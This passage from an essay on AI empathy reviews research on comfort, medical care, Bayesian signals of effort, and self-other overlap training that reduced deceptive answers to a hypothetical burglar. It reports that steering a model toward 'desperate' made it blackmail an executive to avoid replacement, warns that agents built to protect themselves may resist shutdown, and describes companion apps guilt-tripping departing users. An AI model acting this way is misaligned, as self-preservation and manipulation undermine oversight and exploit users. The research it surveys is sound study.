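The study's design may partly explain this combination of choices and ratings, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. People rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so someone who took a problem at work to the AI and a bereavement to a human was rating replies to very different troubles. Rubin's team and, in 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues avoided this by assigning the labels at random. Yin's participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as AI. When the labels were accurate, these effects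 roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by the AI and by humans.

### Whether comfort has to cost something

Perry argued in 2023 that people value empathy partly because it is hard work. A friend has limited time and emotional energy, and giving you some of it shows that you matter to her. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) extends this argument, claiming that you can infer from a person's empathy how close the two of you are and whether she is likely to be there for you later, but that you can infer less if the empathy takes little effort or is automated.

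Bayes' rule shows how this could work. If C means that a friend is committed to you and E is a kind act, then

odds of C after E = odds of C before × P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C).

If you think a friend is as likely to be committed as not, some invented figures show how much her actions should change your mind. If 60% of committed friends and 20% of others would spend an evening at your home, her visit raises the probability that she is committed to 75%. If 90% of committed friends and 80% of others would send a thoughtful message, her message raises it only to 53%. Once an AI can write that message in seconds, the two percentages move closer together, and the message is almost no evidence of commitment. This reasoning would explain why, in another of Rubin's results, people found a reply less empathic the more they suspected that its human writer had used AI to edit it.

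Wenger's results support half of Perry's argument. People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But in all four studies, they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Perhaps they were judging how much work the text seemed to contain, without considering that it took the AI no effort. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports further experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

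The human comforters in these studies were strangers on a survey website, who wouldn't be there to help later. The comparisons therefore leave out what Perry thinks human empathy is for. Comparing an AI with a close friend would be more informative, and would probably favour the friend by more.

Even so, if help matters because the helper gives something up, the helper need not share the feeling. An alexithymic friend of the woman who felt relieved after her father's death might feel almost none of her relief, yet drive her to the funeral and stay until the last guest has gone. He has given up a day for her, and she has learned that she can rely on him. A chatbot that answers her at two in the morning may comfort her, but it would answer anyone, so she can't tell from its answer whether she matters to it.

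### Empathy in medicine

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) makes the stronger claim that empathic AI in medical care is "impossible, immoral, or both". It cites evidence that patients disclose more to doctors who seem emotionally attuned to them, are more likely to follow treatment if they think the doctor is genuinely worried, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis if they feel the doctor is going through it with them. It argues that all these benefits depend on the patient's sense that someone cares.

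They argue that AI empathy is impossible because emotion guides a doctor's attention to what matters to a particular patient, while an AI can only apply general patterns to the patient's data. This was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now. Claude Sonnet 4.5's "terrified" vector responds to a single dangerous number in a cheerful message, so a model can pick out what matters in one person's situation. They also argue that an AI has no motive to help. In their view, empathy requires an emotional being whose attention follows the patient's shifts of feeling, but it doesn't require any special inner experience. They think this would rule out even a conscious machine if it lacked a motive to help.

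The argument that empathic AI is immoral is harder to answer. If the benefits depend on what the patient believes, an AI could provide them by posing as a caring person, but that would be deception. If the patient knows it is an AI, Montemayor and colleagues accept that it may be useful, like a diary that answers back, but they would call it feedback on emotions, not empathy. They fear that calling it empathy would help hospitals that are short of money to replace nurses and would lower what patients expect from people, a danger that does not depend on whether models feel anything.

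Others think the standard is too high. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which an AI could plausibly do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the answer depends on the AI's job. An assistant that helps someone with daily tasks need not make them feel loved, but in psychotherapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness, feeling cared for may be part of why the treatment works.

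### Patience without limits

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) considers whether AI empathy helps people, leaving aside whether it is real. People avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising, favour their own group and bend rules for those they pity. ChatGPT did none of this in the researchers' trials. For example, when asked to favour someone it had just sympathised with, it declined, citing fairness.

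These trials tested one chatbot with prompts modelled on classic experiments, so they show little about how models treat different groups of people over months of conversation. Williams and Rosman also conclude that high cognitive and low affective empathy lets models give support without fatigue or bias, but they measured neither.

Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that people who get used to an AI's endless patience may find their friends disappointing, or may leave comforting others to a machine. They also warn that an AI might validate someone's wish to exploit people close to them. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, and that people need others to disagree with them.

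Shared feeling might not reduce this last risk. When a man complains bitterly about his wife, a listener who catches his anger is probably more likely to take his side than one who only understands it. Strengthening Claude Sonnet 4.5's "loving" vector likewise made the model go along more readily with a frightened user's delusion.

### Reading people without being moved by them

Montemayor and colleagues also ask whether an AI with excellent cognitive empathy and no emotional empathy would be a "psychopathic" machine. The worry is that such a system could recognise when someone is lonely, frightened or eager to please, and choose the words most likely to influence them. A victim's distress restrains most people from doing further harm. An AI that shared no feelings would lack this restraint and could exploit what it recognised.

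The stereotype of a psychopath as someone who reads people well and feels nothing is too simple. Montemayor and colleagues write that psychopathic patients are very good at cognitive empathy. But many are poor at recognising fear, and some seem able to respond to others' pain when asked to try. A language model that read people well and felt nothing would fit the stereotype better than most psychopathic people do.

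The analogy also leaves out motive. A con man wants money, and sharing his victim's misery might stop him from taking it. The children in Blair's account have impulses of their own to restrain, whereas a model's aims come from its training and instructions. If those aims are harmless, no restraint is needed. If they are harmful, developers can try restraints other than shared feeling, such as training the model to refuse or having another system monitor it, though these are imperfect, as human sympathy is.

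The most immediate danger may come from the aims of the companies that build the models. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. About two-fifths of the time, the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such messages kept people chatting longer. Manipulating users this way takes some skill with emotions and a business that profits when people stay. If an app did feel lonely when its users left, it would have another reason to send these messages.

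### Proposals for artificial empathy

Some researchers nevertheless want to build the brake into AI. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and colleagues argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising and displaying emotion, and that this would produce sociopathic machines. They proposed giving artificial agents a kind of vulnerability. An agent would have to maintain an internal condition, as an animal maintains its temperature and energy, and would learn to treat threats to others as threats to itself.

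Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a simple version in 2024. Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to keep an internal state, such as energy, near a healthy level. Some could observe a partner's state, which the researchers compared to cognitive empathy. For others, a partner's poor condition also worsened their own, which the researchers compared to affective empathy. In three small environments, agents learned to help only when their states were linked in this way.

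This looks like strong support for shared feeling, but the result follows largely from what the agents were trying to achieve. Let d₁ be how far an agent is from its healthy level and d₂ how far its partner is. An agent that minimises only d₁ has no reason to give food away, however clearly it sees that d₂ is high. Linking the states makes d₁ rise with d₂, which supplies a reason. But the designers could also have told the agent to minimise

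d₁ + w × d₂,

where w is the weight it gives to its partner. It would then share food without its own condition changing at all. The experiment shows that knowing about another's need isn't enough to produce help. It does not show that the missing motive has to be shared distress, and a direct concern for the partner's welfare would do as well.

Giving machines needs of their own also carries a risk, because an agent built to protect its own condition may resist people who want to switch it off. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it far more likely to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

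### Self-other overlap

In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried a more limited approach that needs no artificial body. They took the idea from brain research, including a study in which people who had donated a kidney to a stranger showed unusually similar responses in the anterior insula to their own pain and to another person's. They reasoned that a model has to represent itself and its target differently to deceive, so making the representations more alike might make deception harder.

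They gave language models pairs of prompts that were almost identical, except that one concerned the model itself and the other concerned someone else. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference in its internal activity:

L = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the activity of unit i for the prompt about the model, oᵢ is its activity for the prompt about the other person, and n is the number of units. L is zero when the two sets of activity are identical. The training did not reward honest answers.

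In the main test, the researchers told the model that a burglar called Bob wanted to steal an expensive object, and asked which of two rooms it would direct him to. They counted sending him to the room with the cheap object as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
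| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little or none of their general ability. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers also reported less deception in other scenarios, including a treasure hunt and an escape room, though the size of the effect varied by model. In a separate experiment, simulated agents that could lure an opponent to the wrong place did so less after similar training.

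These effects are large for training that includes no mention of lying, and they have at least two possible explanations. The training may have made the models less inclined to trick Bob, or it may have led them to answer a question about Bob as if it were about themselves. A model asked where it would look for something valuable would name the room with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob. The researchers checked that the trained models could still tell their own perspective from Bob's, so the second explanation can't fully account for the effects. A better test would use a visitor who wants the cheap object, because an honest model would send him to it and a model that confused his wishes with its own would not.

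The test also shows that honesty can be very different from empathy. Most people would think it right to mislead a burglar, and telling him where the valuables are is unkind to the owner. The training pairs weren't designed to reproduce anyone's emotions either. Taken too far, the method could also blur the distinction between self and other that the Self to Other Model requires. The method may be useful for reducing deception, but it isn't evidence about whether a model that shared people's feelings would treat them well.

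### Bloom's objection to shared feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, argued in his 2016 book *Against Empathy* that sharing feelings is a bad guide to morality even in people. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves. Nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. Bloom instead recommends compassion combined with reasoning about what would do the most good.

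His best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a charity's waiting list, and could move her ahead of other children who needed help more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

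On this view, an AI that advises millions of people or helps to allocate hospital beds should not feel each applicant's distress, because it would then be swayed most by whoever described their suffering most vividly.

But Batson designed his experiment to produce empathic concern, which people can feel for Sheri without feeling ill or frightened themselves. So the unfairness may come from caring about one child more than the rest, whether or not that caring comes from shared feeling. An AI designed to care about whichever user it is talking to might be just as unfair to everyone outside the conversation, even if it shared no feelings.

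Safety, then, depends on whose welfare a system's choices take into account, and how reliably. People can be concerned for someone without sharing that person's feelings, though their concern may require some emotion, and nobody knows whether concern in a machine would too. But researchers can test, without first deciding whether a model feels anything, what it does when helping a user conflicts with pleasing them, or with the interests of its developer or a third person.

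### How far the comparison with alexithymia goes

A fluent model without feelings would be close to the reverse of an alexithymic person, who has feelings but lacks the words for them. The comparison mainly shows that statements about feelings can be unreliable evidence of them. An alexithymic man who says he feels nothing at a funeral may be mistaken, and a model that outputs "I am heartbroken" may be repeating what bereaved people write.

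The man may learn over time that a tight chest and poor sleep are what grief is like for him, because he has a feeling to discover. But a model may have no feeling to discover, so training it to talk about emotions differently might not make its statements more accurate.

Language models do well on written tests of emotion recognition, although Bird and Viding's account of alexithymia implies that a model without feelings would struggle to read people. If the models feel nothing, they must reach the answers some other way. That would show that people's emotions can often be inferred from text without any feeling, but not that people infer them that way.

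We can't use Patil and Silani's findings about alexithymia and moral dilemmas to predict how a model will behave. The people they studied grew up with human needs and attachments, while a model's choices depend on how its developers trained it.

Autism is an even worse comparison, although people sometimes describe machines as autistic. In Santiesteban and Bird's experiment, autistic adults had lower affective empathy mostly because they misread people, whereas the imagined machine reads people accurately but shares none of their feelings.
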